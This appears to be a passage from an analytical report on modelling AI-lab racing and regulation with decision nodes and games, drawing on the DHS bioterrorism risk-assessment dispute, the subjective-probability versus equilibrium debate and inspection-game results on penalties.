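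If a client has only two or three well-defined options, the risk model may not need a decision node for the labs. An analyst can work out how the labs would respond to each option and enter the results as rows in a table. But ten possible strengths of tool combined with ten possible levels of legal liability would need a hundred rows, and anyone who later revised the size of the prize would have to reconsider all of them. The game uses the same few payoff formulas for every combination.

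### Two labs and two nodes

So far the modeller has used a single node for racing, so the labs are either both Fast or both Careful. The modeller could instead give each lab its own node with a 20% probability of Fast. Without an arrow between the nodes or a common cause, the labs' choices are independent. Both labs are then Fast in 4% of cases, exactly one in 32%, and neither in 64%. The risk is 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.05, or 12.4%.

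Each lab is just as likely to be Fast as before, yet the risk is 2.4 percentage points higher. When the labs choose independently, their Fast choices coincide less often, so at least one lab is Fast in 36% of cases, up from 20%. This raises the risk because one Fast lab is almost as dangerous as two (25% risk versus 30%). This version of the model is no better for assessing the tool, which appears to reduce the risk from 12.4% to about 8%.

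The two independent probabilities also conflict with the labs' incentives. A lab that believed its rival had a 20% chance of being Fast would expect 37.3 points from Careful and 38.8 from Fast, so it would choose Fast. A rival with the same belief would do the same. A lab does better with Careful only if it puts the chance of a Fast rival below 10%.

Some experimental evidence also counts against independence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment does not directly test the two-lab example, because the labs in that example cannot see each other's moves. Real labs can see at least some of what their rivals do, so in that respect they are more like the experiment's participants than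 the example's labs.

### What the game leaves open

The game has a gap of its own. With the tool, it gives a single answer of 15%. Without the tool, it gives 5% if the labs settle on Careful and 30% if they settle on Fast, and nothing in the payoffs determines which. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each lab independently picks Fast with a probability of 10%, for a risk of about 9%.)

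Hammond and colleagues accept that a question about a game may have more than one answer. In their example, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm's automated system decides whether to offer a job. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. They suggest reporting all the answers, giving an upper or lower bound, or assigning probabilities to the actors' strategies. The last option requires a judgment from outside the game, and how to make that judgment is itself disputed.

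The decision about the tool depends on what the labs would have done without it. The tool triples the risk, from 5% to 15%, if they would have been Careful, but halves it, from 30% to 15%, if they would have raced anyway. It therefore reduces the expected risk if the chance of racing without it is above 40%, even after allowing for the labs' response. The modeller's 20% estimate can still fill the row of the table that the game leaves open, but it was a mistake to use it for the other row too.

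### Evidence on risk compensation

The example assumes that the labs respond fully to the tool. In other fields, researchers have looked for a similar response, called *risk compensation*, in which people who feel safer take more risks. The best-known early study is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 evaluation of American car safety standards. He reasoned that people would drive safer cars more aggressively, and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, says that later work showed Peltzman's results were wrong, and that the concept of risk compensation has outlived its usefulness in HIV prevention.

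Later evidence is mixed, and much of it shows little compensation. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on whether masks made people less careful in other ways and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when another person wore a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue, and its results suggest that participants backed away from people without masks more than they moved closer to people with them.

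Male circumcision reduces men's risk of catching HIV. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reports that randomised trials also found little or no extra risk-taking among the circumcised men, although the intensive health education in the trials may have helped limit it. A meta-analysis cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that bicycle helmets reduced injuries, with only limited evidence of negative effects.

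*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a contrary result. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks. The helmet could not have protected anyone from those risks, so the effect differs from the one in the two-lab example, where the labs speed up because fast work really has become less dangerous.

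These findings are a good reason to doubt the 1 in the racing table. If the tool raised the probability of racing from 20% to only 30%, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 8%. That is still below the original 10%, though the benefit is smaller than the 7% figure implied. The tool increases the risk only if it pushes the probability of racing above 50%. At exactly 50%, the labs' response cancels the benefit and the risk returns to 10%, which matches the theory that people seek to maintain a fixed level of risk.

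It is less clear how far findings about pedestrians and cyclists apply to AI labs. A cyclist who rides faster in a helmet is not competing with other cyclists for a prize. In the example, the tool gives a lab a reason to speed up when its rival is Careful, and the rival then has a strong reason to speed up too, because it would otherwise be left with 12.5 points. Most studies of risk compensation do not include this second step, so they may understate how strongly competitors would respond. However, habits, commitments and staff may make real labs slower to respond than the players in a game.

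### What drives the reversal

The result depends on how close the labs already were to racing. Without the tool, Careful was the better response to a Careful rival by only 1.5 points, and only because the labs feared a catastrophe. A tool that reduced that fear was likely to make racing the better response.

Speed also has to bring a large advantage. With the tool in place, being Fast against a Careful rival is worthwhile only if it gives the lab more than about a 59% chance of winning, and in the example it gives 80%. In a market where the second lab to arrive does nearly as well as the first, both labs being Careful might still be an equilibrium with the same tool.

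The equilibrium also depends on the labs' own losses. Each lab loses 50 points in a catastrophe, half the value of the prize, however much everyone else loses. If a liability law or some other measure raised that loss above about 256 points, both labs choosing Careful would be an equilibrium even with the tool. In the model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab likewise bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

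Finally, the tool makes only fast work safer. A tool that instead halved the danger of careful work, from 0.05 to 0.025, would widen the advantage of Careful over Fast against a Careful rival from 1.5 points to 3.75. If a tool halved both dangers, Fast would be the better choice against a Careful rival, earning 61.75 points to Careful's 47.5. Faster safety research can also favour restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that wait for safety research can advance as fast as it does, so they give up less by not racing when it speeds up.

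## The dispute over modelling terrorists as random events

A real government model had a weakness similar to the one in the worked example. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the risk that terrorists would use biological weapons. The assessment represented both the terrorists' choices and the government's own as chance nodes. A committee of outside scientists advised the Department not to base decisions on the assessment, and the argument that followed is the closest precedent for the question of whether to model AI developers and governments this way.

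### The 2006 assessment

A presidential directive of 2004 required an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. A contractor for the Department of Homeland Security adapted methods from reactor safety to produce it. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the assessment as an event tree with 17 stages. These run from how often a group attempts an attack, through its choices of target and weapon, to whether the authorities intercept or detect the attack. The tree has up to about a billion paths, and the outcome at every stage is modelled as random, even when it is a choice made by the terrorists or the authorities.

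Experts gave a range of probabilities for each outcome. The program drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges, solved the tree for each set, and combined the paths with separate estimates of how many people would die. Its main output was a ranking of 28 biological agents by expected deaths, scaled to sum to 1.

Because the ranking was scaled, an official could not use it to decide whether new detectors were worth their price. The Council's reviewers pointed out that if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no figure in the ranking would change. An official could still use the ranking to choose which of two agents to study first.

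### The committee's objection

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, set up the committee in 2006 at the Department's request. The committee's central objection was that the Department had treated the probability of a terrorist's choice as an input to the analysis, when it should have been an output.

The committee's best illustration resembles the previous section's test of changing another number and asking whether the actor would choose differently. Suppose scientists discover that one agent is much more harmful than they thought. A terrorist who wanted to cause deaths and knew of the discovery would be more likely to choose that agent. In the 2006 model, the analysts would raise the estimate of deaths, but the probability of choosing that agent would stay the same.

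Repeated attacks raised a similar problem. In the tree, terrorists who had succeeded once had the same probability of succeeding in each further attack. If that probability were 90%, the expected number of attacks would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, but the Department's formula gave 1.25. The Department admitted the mistake but said it did not affect the ranking, because the scaling cancelled it out. The committee expected every probability in the tree to change after a first attack, so it thought even the correct formula would be of little use.

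Five members of the committee added a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that if the method had been applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But a small figure for one path is not an error, because the tree adds up all the paths. The members also object that terrorists do not assign probabilities to their own choices. That is true, but a chance node only represents the analyst's uncertainty about those choices.

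### Three alternatives

The committee proposed three replacements and thought that some combination of them would probably work best.

The simplest alternative is a decision tree drawn from the attacker's side. It keeps much of the 2006 tree but turns each terrorist choice into a decision node, where the attacker picks the option with the highest expected damage. The government's actions stay as chance nodes because the attacker is uncertain about them. If the government adds a defence, analysts change the probabilities it directly affects, such as the chance of interception, and solve the tree again. The attacker's choice can then change without experts having to re-estimate it. The National Academies committee noted that analysts could build this version quickly with commercial software.

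The second alternative adds the government's decisions. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, call it defender-attacker-defender optimisation. The government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. In symbols, the government solves

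min over *d* of ( max over *a* of ( min over *m* of damage(*d*, *a*, *m*) ) )

where *d* is the defence, *a* the attack and *m* the response afterwards. The attacker can observe the defences because a national programme is too large to hide from taxpayers, and therefore from terrorists.

Brown and colleagues give a small abstract example in which the government has a budget of 3 and can afford one of two defences, called North and South here. The table shows the damage before any response.

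| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| North (cost 2) | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| South (cost 3) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose experts had put the probabilities of the three attacks at 10%, 70% and 20%. If those probabilities are fixed, the expected damage is 5.9 with North and 7.6 with South, so the government would buy North. But an attacker who saw North in place would choose attack 1, which North does nothing to stop, and cause damage of 10. The optimisation therefore selects South. South also lets the government divide its response between two measures, which reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 to 6.5 each. Attack 1 would do less damage, so the attacker can cause at most 6.5.

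The remaining alternative is a game in which the payoffs are uncertain. The statistician David Banks, a member of the committee, describes the method in his talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each defence, a column for each attack and a payoff in each cell. A computer then generates many versions of the table from experts' estimates of the payoffs and solves each one. The share of versions in which a defence comes out best estimates the probability that it is the best choice.

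Banks compared rules for choosing a defence in an exercise with four levels of defence and three possibilities: no attack, a minor attack or a major one. Choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case cost led to the most extensive defence in 39 of 100 simulated tables and the most limited one in 13. Choosing the defence with the lowest expected cost, using an assumed probability of attack for each defence, led to the most limited one in 99.

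One of the simulated tables shows why the rules disagree. The most limited defence costs $1.5 billion if there is no attack, $16.3 billion if there is a minor one and $29.3 billion if there is a major one. The most extensive costs $2.4 billion, $2.9 billion and $4.4 billion. The extensive defence is far better in the worst case, but the limited defence has a slightly lower expected cost, $2.37 billion compared with $2.41 billion, because the assumed probability of no attack was 95% even with the limited defence. When Banks assumed that attacks were much more likely, the two rules gave more similar results. Even with the terrorists modelled as players, the choice of defence still depended on whether the government minimised its expected cost or its worst-case cost.

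### The Department's reply

DHS (2008), responding to a draft of the committee's report, accepted most of the recommendations but rejected the verdict. It argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists want and how they decide, so their figures already allowed for an intelligent opponent. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this.

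This is a fair answer to the committee's statement that the probabilities were independent of the consequences of an attack. But the model did not include the analysts' reasoning, so when an estimate of deaths changed, the probability of an attack stayed the same until someone asked the analysts again. Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking AI have the same limitation.

The Department also criticised the alternatives. It argued that the decision tree and the optimisation assume terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which the government itself could not always predict after a decade of work on models. A realistic version would need estimates of the damage that terrorists *expect*, for which there is even less evidence. (Adversarial risk analysis, which models another actor's decision problem with uncertain inputs, is one way to represent that ignorance.) The committee said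 it wanted to know how well a set of defences would hold up against a capable opponent, not to predict what terrorists would do. It accepted that this approach would give a conservative estimate of the risk.

That makes sense for comparing defences against the same threat, but it is less help to a government deciding how much to spend on biodefence. The committee wanted to drop the stage of the tree that covers how often groups attempt an attack. In the optimisation by Brown and colleagues, the probabilities of the different attacks add up to 1, so an attack always happens. As it stands, the optimisation leaves out the benefit of deterring terrorists from attacking at all.

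The Department also had some evidence for its approach. It asked two specialists, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to review the literature and poll leading risk analysts, and it interpreted the results as showing that giving probabilities to terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. A simpler analysis that the Department ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the details of the event tree, but it does not show that the ranking would stay the same after a new defence was introduced.

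### Can experts simply reassess the probabilities?

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the method more fully in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They used a common formula in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote the article's central claim that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. On this view, a new defence against attack is one more piece of knowledge, and experts can reassess the probability of each attack once it is in place.

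This is right for a client who wants to know the current level of risk, but a client choosing between defences can't wait until one is in place. The experts would have to give a separate set of probabilities in advance for how terrorists would respond to each option. Ten possible investments, each funded or not, make 1,024 combinations, and the 2006 tree used at least 5,448 probabilities for each agent. Many of the probabilities would be the same for every combination, but someone would still have to work out which ones.

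A model can represent each of the two actors' choices as either chance nodes or decision nodes, so there are four possible models.

| | Attacker's choices are chance nodes | Attacker's choices are decision nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Defender's choices are chance nodes** | The 2006 event tree | The attacker's decision tree |
| **Defender's choices are decision nodes** | A decision tree for the defender | Defender-attacker-defender optimisation, or a game |

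The 2006 assessment modelled neither side as making decisions. The defence by Ezell and colleagues works best for a model in which the Department chooses and the probability of each attack depends on its choice. Part of the committee's complaint was that the Department had not made even its own choices decision nodes, and switching to this kind of model would fix that without any theory of terrorists' aims. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) later compared several of these kinds of model on a single example.

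Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, and two colleagues at West Point, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, compared the standard method with a defender-attacker-defender model. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they found that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total risk. They still saw a role for probabilities in estimating what adversaries can do, how vulnerable targets are and how bad an attack would be.

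A hypothetical example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose experts give attack X a probability of 70% and attack Y 30%, and the damage would be 4 from X and 8 from Y. X then contributes 2.8 to the risk and Y 2.4, so X ranks first and the total is 5.2. An attacker who knows these figures and wants to do the most damage chooses Y, which puts Y first and raises the risk to 8. Assuming such an attacker can never lower the total, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The second finding therefore depends on how closely real terrorists resemble this attacker, which the Department had questioned.

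### Attackers who read the ranking or do their own research

Brown, who had also served on the committee, and Cox made a different case against the 2010 defence. Their argument assumes only that terrorists can gather information, not that they maximise damage.

In their first example, an attacker knows how the government's experts have ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the government may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, which leaves the third. The ranking is self-defeating, because the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. In the second example, the attacker has little idea what would work and attempts whichever attack the government considers most likely to succeed. This ranking is self-fulfilling, and a random one would have been just as accurate. The experts could give the same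 estimates in both cases, so the quality of their judgment does not determine whether they are right.

These are extreme cases of reflexive estimates, and they apply only if the attacker learns the ranking. The 2006 assessment was secret, though terrorists might have guessed part of it from the defences the government later bought. Brown and Cox do not rely on this, because their main example works even if the defender's analysis never leaks.

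An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Both sides know these figures. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The government can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split its budget between the two targets, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and always chooses the plan more likely to work.

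On these figures the attacker will choose B, so the obvious policy is to guard B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker then falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

- guarding only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
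- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, because guarding B does nothing when the attacker discovers that B would fail. The same assumptions give the expected deaths for other things the attacker could learn.

| What the attacker can learn before acting | Expected deaths, guarding only B | Expected deaths, splitting the defence |
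| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest across everything the attacker might know. In this example, that option is the split defence, whose worst expected loss is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for the alternative.

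A government willing to use probabilities could also reach a sensible answer. If it considers only the first two rows and believes there is more than a 62.5% chance that the attacker can test plan B, it should split the defence; otherwise, it should guard B. The attack can remain a chance node in this calculation, provided its probabilities come from an account of what the attacker may learn, which Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model. Their example is therefore a strong objection to using the defender's current best guess, but not to every use of probability.

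One of their conclusions does not follow from the numbers. They say the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then sometimes finds that neither would work and gives up. The chance of an attempt does fall from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore also 72%, the same as when the attacker can research only B and higher than the 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

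The government's records can also mislead it if attackers know something the records leave out. In another example, skilled attackers have mostly used one method and less skilled attackers the other.

| Successful attacks | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

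B works almost twice as often as A for both groups, but a government that sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is about four times as dangerous and strengthen its defences against A. If the new defences made every attacker switch from A to B and these success rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The government has records of how often B succeeded when mostly unskilled attackers chose it, but it needs to know how often B would succeed if everyone had to use it. Pearl and Russell used the sprinkler to illustrate this difference between observing a variable and setting it.

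### What the Department did next

The Department said its 2008 assessment already included several of the committee's recommendations, among them a wider range of economic effects. It kept a relative scale for the results because its clients in the White House had asked for one. It also planned and budgeted for work on decision-analysis methods in the 2009 financial year. Parnell and colleagues judged that none of the changes in the 2008 assessment would have altered the committee's view of the method.

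Three years later, Brown and Cox reported that the Department was still promoting expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of models of how attackers decide. It also required grant applicants to submit tables that set threat against consequence. Both accounts come from former committee members, so they are not neutral, but the Department, in its own reply, also described the decision models as future work.

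### From terrorists to labs and governments

The precedent applies most directly to AI misuse. The criminals and spies in the cyber models by Murray and colleagues look for weak points, much as terrorists do. But it would often be wrong to assume that such attackers try to maximise damage. A ransomware gang wants money and may prefer a victim who can afford the ransom to one whose failure would do the most harm.

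Labs differ from terrorists in a more basic way, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. Research made the terrorist in Brown and Cox's example more likely to succeed, but it can make a lab less likely to cause harm. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is dangerous and a 50% chance that the lab will release it. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that the lab releases a dangerous system. But if the lab can test the system accurately and will release it only if it is safe, the chance is zero, even though the probability of a release is still 50%. If the lab would release the system whatever the tests showed, the chance would be 50%. The regulator therefore needs to know what the lab wants as well as what it can find out.

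For the same reason, planning for the worst case is not always the cautious choice. In the two-lab example, a government that planned only for the worst case, in which both labs race, would fund the safety tool, even though the tool raises the risk if the labs would otherwise have been Careful. The committee's optimisation avoids this mistake for terrorists because it assumes they always do the most damage they can, with or without a new defence.

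The leading labs are also few and well known. The Department's experts had to guess at the aims of groups they might never have heard of, while a regulator can question a lab's managers, demand its documents and watch what it does. This makes a decision node easier to fill in, but a lab's answers aren't necessarily reliable, since a lab that expects regulation has reasons to present itself as careful, and with so few labs there are few past decisions to check the answers against.

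Finally, labs and governments can negotiate. None of the committee's three alternatives has a stage for this, and players with directly opposed aims would have little to negotiate about. The two labs have something to agree on, but with the tool, either could gain by breaking a promise to be Careful. A model of their choices must therefore include who could check such an agreement and what a lab would lose by breaking it. The case for secrecy also differs, because a government has good reason to hide its ranking of likely attacks from terrorists but may want every lab to read its estimate of the danger of racing.

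## Subjective probability or equilibrium: two ways to predict another actor's choice

The Department of Homeland Security asked intelligence analysts how likely each attack was, while its critics wanted to work out the attacker's choice from the attacker's aims. *Management Science* had published a more general version of this debate in 1982. One side held that a player should put a probability on an opponent's move just as on tomorrow's weather, while the other held that the opponent's rationality limits which probabilities make sense.

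A small game with invented numbers shows where the two methods differ. A lab can break a safety rule or comply with it. Breaking the rule gains the lab 2 points, but the lab also loses 10 if a regulator inspects. The regulator loses 1 point by inspecting. Catching a breach is worth 4 points to the regulator, because an uncaught breach does that much harm. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

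| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab breaks the rule | Lab −8, regulator −1 | Lab 2, regulator −4 |
| Lab complies | Lab 0, regulator −1 | Lab 0, regulator 0 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the lab breaks the rule, the regulator wants to inspect, and if the regulator inspects, the lab wants to comply. But inspecting a lab that complies is a waste, and a lab that expects no inspection wants to break the rule.

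### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, start from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Applied to this case, their argument is that the regulator does not know what the lab will do, and a rational decision-maker gives every uncertain event a probability and picks the option with the highest expected value. The theory of rational choice does not specify where that probability comes from, so on their view the regulator should use whatever evidence it has about this lab. Inspecting is worthwhile if the probability of a breach is above 25%, the break-even point (0.25 × 4 = 1). The regulator should therefore inspect if it believes the probability is 30% but not if it believes it is 20%, and it does not need to look for an equilibrium in either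 case.

Players who each act on their own subjective probabilities may not reach an equilibrium. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits Kadane and Larkey with pointing this out. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of a breach at 20%, and the lab puts the probability of an inspection at 10%. The lab breaks the rule and the regulator doesn't inspect. Each has made the best choice given its beliefs, but the outcome is not an equilibrium because the regulator would have inspected if it had known the lab would break the rule.

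On this view, Kadane and Larkey think game theory's usual distinctions between two-player and many-player games, and between zero-sum and other games, make little difference. They think it matters more whether the players meet once or repeatedly. A plausible reason is that a regulator who has dealt with the same lab for years has a record it can use to estimate a probability, while a regulator facing its first release decision has none.

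In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, John Harsanyi (1982) disputes the third premise, arguing that setting equilibrium aside discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. For example, the regulator never inspects because it puts the probability of a breach at 20%. A lab that worked this out would break the rule every time, so the regulator cannot keep its 20% estimate if it expects the lab to reason this way. Harsanyi adds that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality from one another.

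Kadane and Larkey can treat the lab's rationality as evidence like any other, but how much that evidence settles is still in dispute. Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* identifies the difficulty of assessing an adversary's probabilities as the key objection to the subjective approach, and traces this objection to Harsanyi. The paper also criticizes equilibrium analysis, which usually requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs as well as its own. One version allows players to have private information, but they must still share the same probabilities about what each might be hiding. A lab that wants to keep its plans from a regulator has no reason to supply those probabilities.

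Several notes responding to the exchange appeared in the same journal the next year. Kahan, in *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, described the two approaches as closely related but different in ways that matter for practical decisions. Rothkopf, in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, looked for a middle ground by modeling competitors as only partly rational.

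### What rationality alone rules out

Two years after the exchange, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out which choices Harsanyi's information rules out. They assumed *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on. The analyst first removes every option that is not a best response to any belief about what the other player will do. The analyst then removes every option that is a best response only if the other player might choose an option already removed, and repeats this step until no more options can be removed. The remaining options are *rationalizable*.

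In the two-lab example with the safety tool, this procedure removes Careful at the first step and predicts a race. In the inspection game it removes nothing, so knowing that the other side is rational doesn't help predict its choice. The lab may break the rule because it expects no inspection. It may expect none because it thinks the regulator expects compliance, and it may think that because it believes the regulator pictures a lab that fears inspection. Every step is rational, but an equally rational chain of beliefs leads to compliance.

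Robert Aumann showed in 1987 that rational players reach a *correlated equilibrium* if they also have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have since learned different things. He had introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and it can be described using a mediator who draws a pair of choices from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying.

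In the inspection game, only one distribution passes this test: the lab breaks the rule with probability 25%, the regulator inspects with probability 20%, and the two choices are independent. In the two-lab game without the tool, many distributions pass, including one in which both labs race with probability 20% and both are Careful otherwise. A single chance node that determines whether both labs race is therefore compatible with rational labs that act on a shared signal, but two independent nodes at 20% each are not.

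The precise figures in the inspection game thus depend on the common prior, which is a much stronger assumption than rationality. Labs and governments disagree openly about how dangerous AI systems are, and differences in information don't obviously explain the disagreement. The theory may also have an internal problem, since Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, argues that an essential condition for the kind of rationality Aumann assumed fails in every game with imperfect information.

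### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella is deciding whether to stay at home when it will probably rain, and a driver in a hurry is deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. Unlike the rain, the police respond to what people do. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the driver's decision like the first one, and he finds this mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

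The fallacy matters most when someone changes a penalty. In the inspection game's equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the general formulas:

probability of a breach = cost of an inspection ÷ value of catching a breach = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

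probability of an inspection = gain from a breach ÷ penalty = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2

If the chance of inspection is 20%, the lab gains 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0 on average from a breach, the same as from complying. If the chance of a breach is 25%, an inspection prevents one point of harm on average, the same as the one point lost by inspecting.

If the legislature doubles the penalty to 20, a modeller who treats inspection as a chance node fixed at 20% calculates that the lab's expected payoff from a breach is 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2, and concludes that the lab will stop breaking the rule. In equilibrium, however, the regulator inspects half as often, and the lab breaks the rule as often as before.

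| | Inspections | Breaches | Breaches nobody catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled | 10% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Cost of inspecting halved | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |

The harsher penalty saves the regulator nothing overall, because the regulator spends 0.1 points less on inspections but suffers 0.1 points more harm from breaches it misses. Cheaper inspections do reduce breaches, because the lab's probability of committing one depends on the regulator's payoffs.

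A modeller who had fixed the probability of *breach* at 25% would have predicted the effect of the doubled penalty correctly, by luck, but would have been wrong about cheaper inspections. Which fixed probability causes the error depends on the policy under study. One way to avoid the error is to have the model generate these probabilities. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), which cites Tsebelis's complaint, officers and thieves both randomise where they go, and the chances of arrest and conviction follow from their choices.

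Harsanyi's 1973 interpretation explains the 25% without assuming that a lab decides by lottery whether to break a rule. Each lab gains slightly more or less from a breach than the others, and only the lab knows how much. Every lab makes a definite choice, and the 25% describes the uncertainty of a regulator who can't see the lab's exact gain. Under this interpretation, a modeller can use an equilibrium probability in a chance node like any other, provided they recalculate it when a payoff changes.

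### Objections to the penalty result

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) saw that the result would undermine much of economic policy analysis if it were general, because such analysis assumes that people respond to incentives. They gave two reasons to think it is not general.

The policy-maker may move first. If the regulator announces that it will inspect 21% of the time and the lab believes it, the lab complies, and the regulator's expected loss falls from 1 point to 0.21. With the doubled penalty, inspecting 11% of the time is enough. The penalty can also determine whether the lab complies. If the regulator has staff to inspect only 15% of the time, the lab's expected payoff from a breach is 0.5 under the old penalty and −1 under the new one.

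The promise is hard to keep because once the lab complies, every inspection is a waste, and a regulator free to choose each week will be tempted to skip some. If the lab foresees this, the two are back in the original game. A law that fixes the number of inspections may therefore make a penalty effective where a regulator with full discretion would not. A risk model with one row for "penalties double" doesn't specify which arrangement is in force.

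Their other reason is that people rarely face an all-or-nothing choice. When crime and enforcement levels can vary continuously, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found equilibria without randomising, in which penalties do affect crime. Tsebelis (1993) replied in *Penalty and Crime* with two further models that gave his original result, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two options.

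Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, resolves part of this disagreement for firms that choose among several distinct levels of compliance and an agency that cannot commit to an inspection rate. Adding a partial compliance option to the inspection game illustrates how. Before any penalty, full compliance lowers the lab's payoff by 2 points and partial compliance lowers it by 1. The penalty is 6 points for partial compliance and 10 for none, and catching partial compliance is worth 2 points to the regulator.

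At first the lab doesn't choose the new option, partial compliance, because with inspections at 20% it costs 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 on average, while full compliance and no compliance each cost 2. If the legislature doubles both penalties, the lab still chooses no compliance 25% of the time. If it doubles only the penalty for no compliance, the lab stops choosing no compliance and splits its choices equally between full and partial compliance, and the regulator inspects one time in six.

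Penalties thus determine which options the lab chooses between, but not how often it picks each one. Small changes in the penalties don't affect the lab's behaviour, as Tsebelis held, but large enough changes can, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen held. In the example, though, the shift in behaviour leaves the harm at stake before any inspection at 1 point, since 0.25 × 4 equals 0.5 × 2.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

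Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds the computer put them in new groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each of them had one inspector. A thief gained 5 points by stealing, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if the inspection caught a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. One experiment began with the low penalty and the other with the high one.

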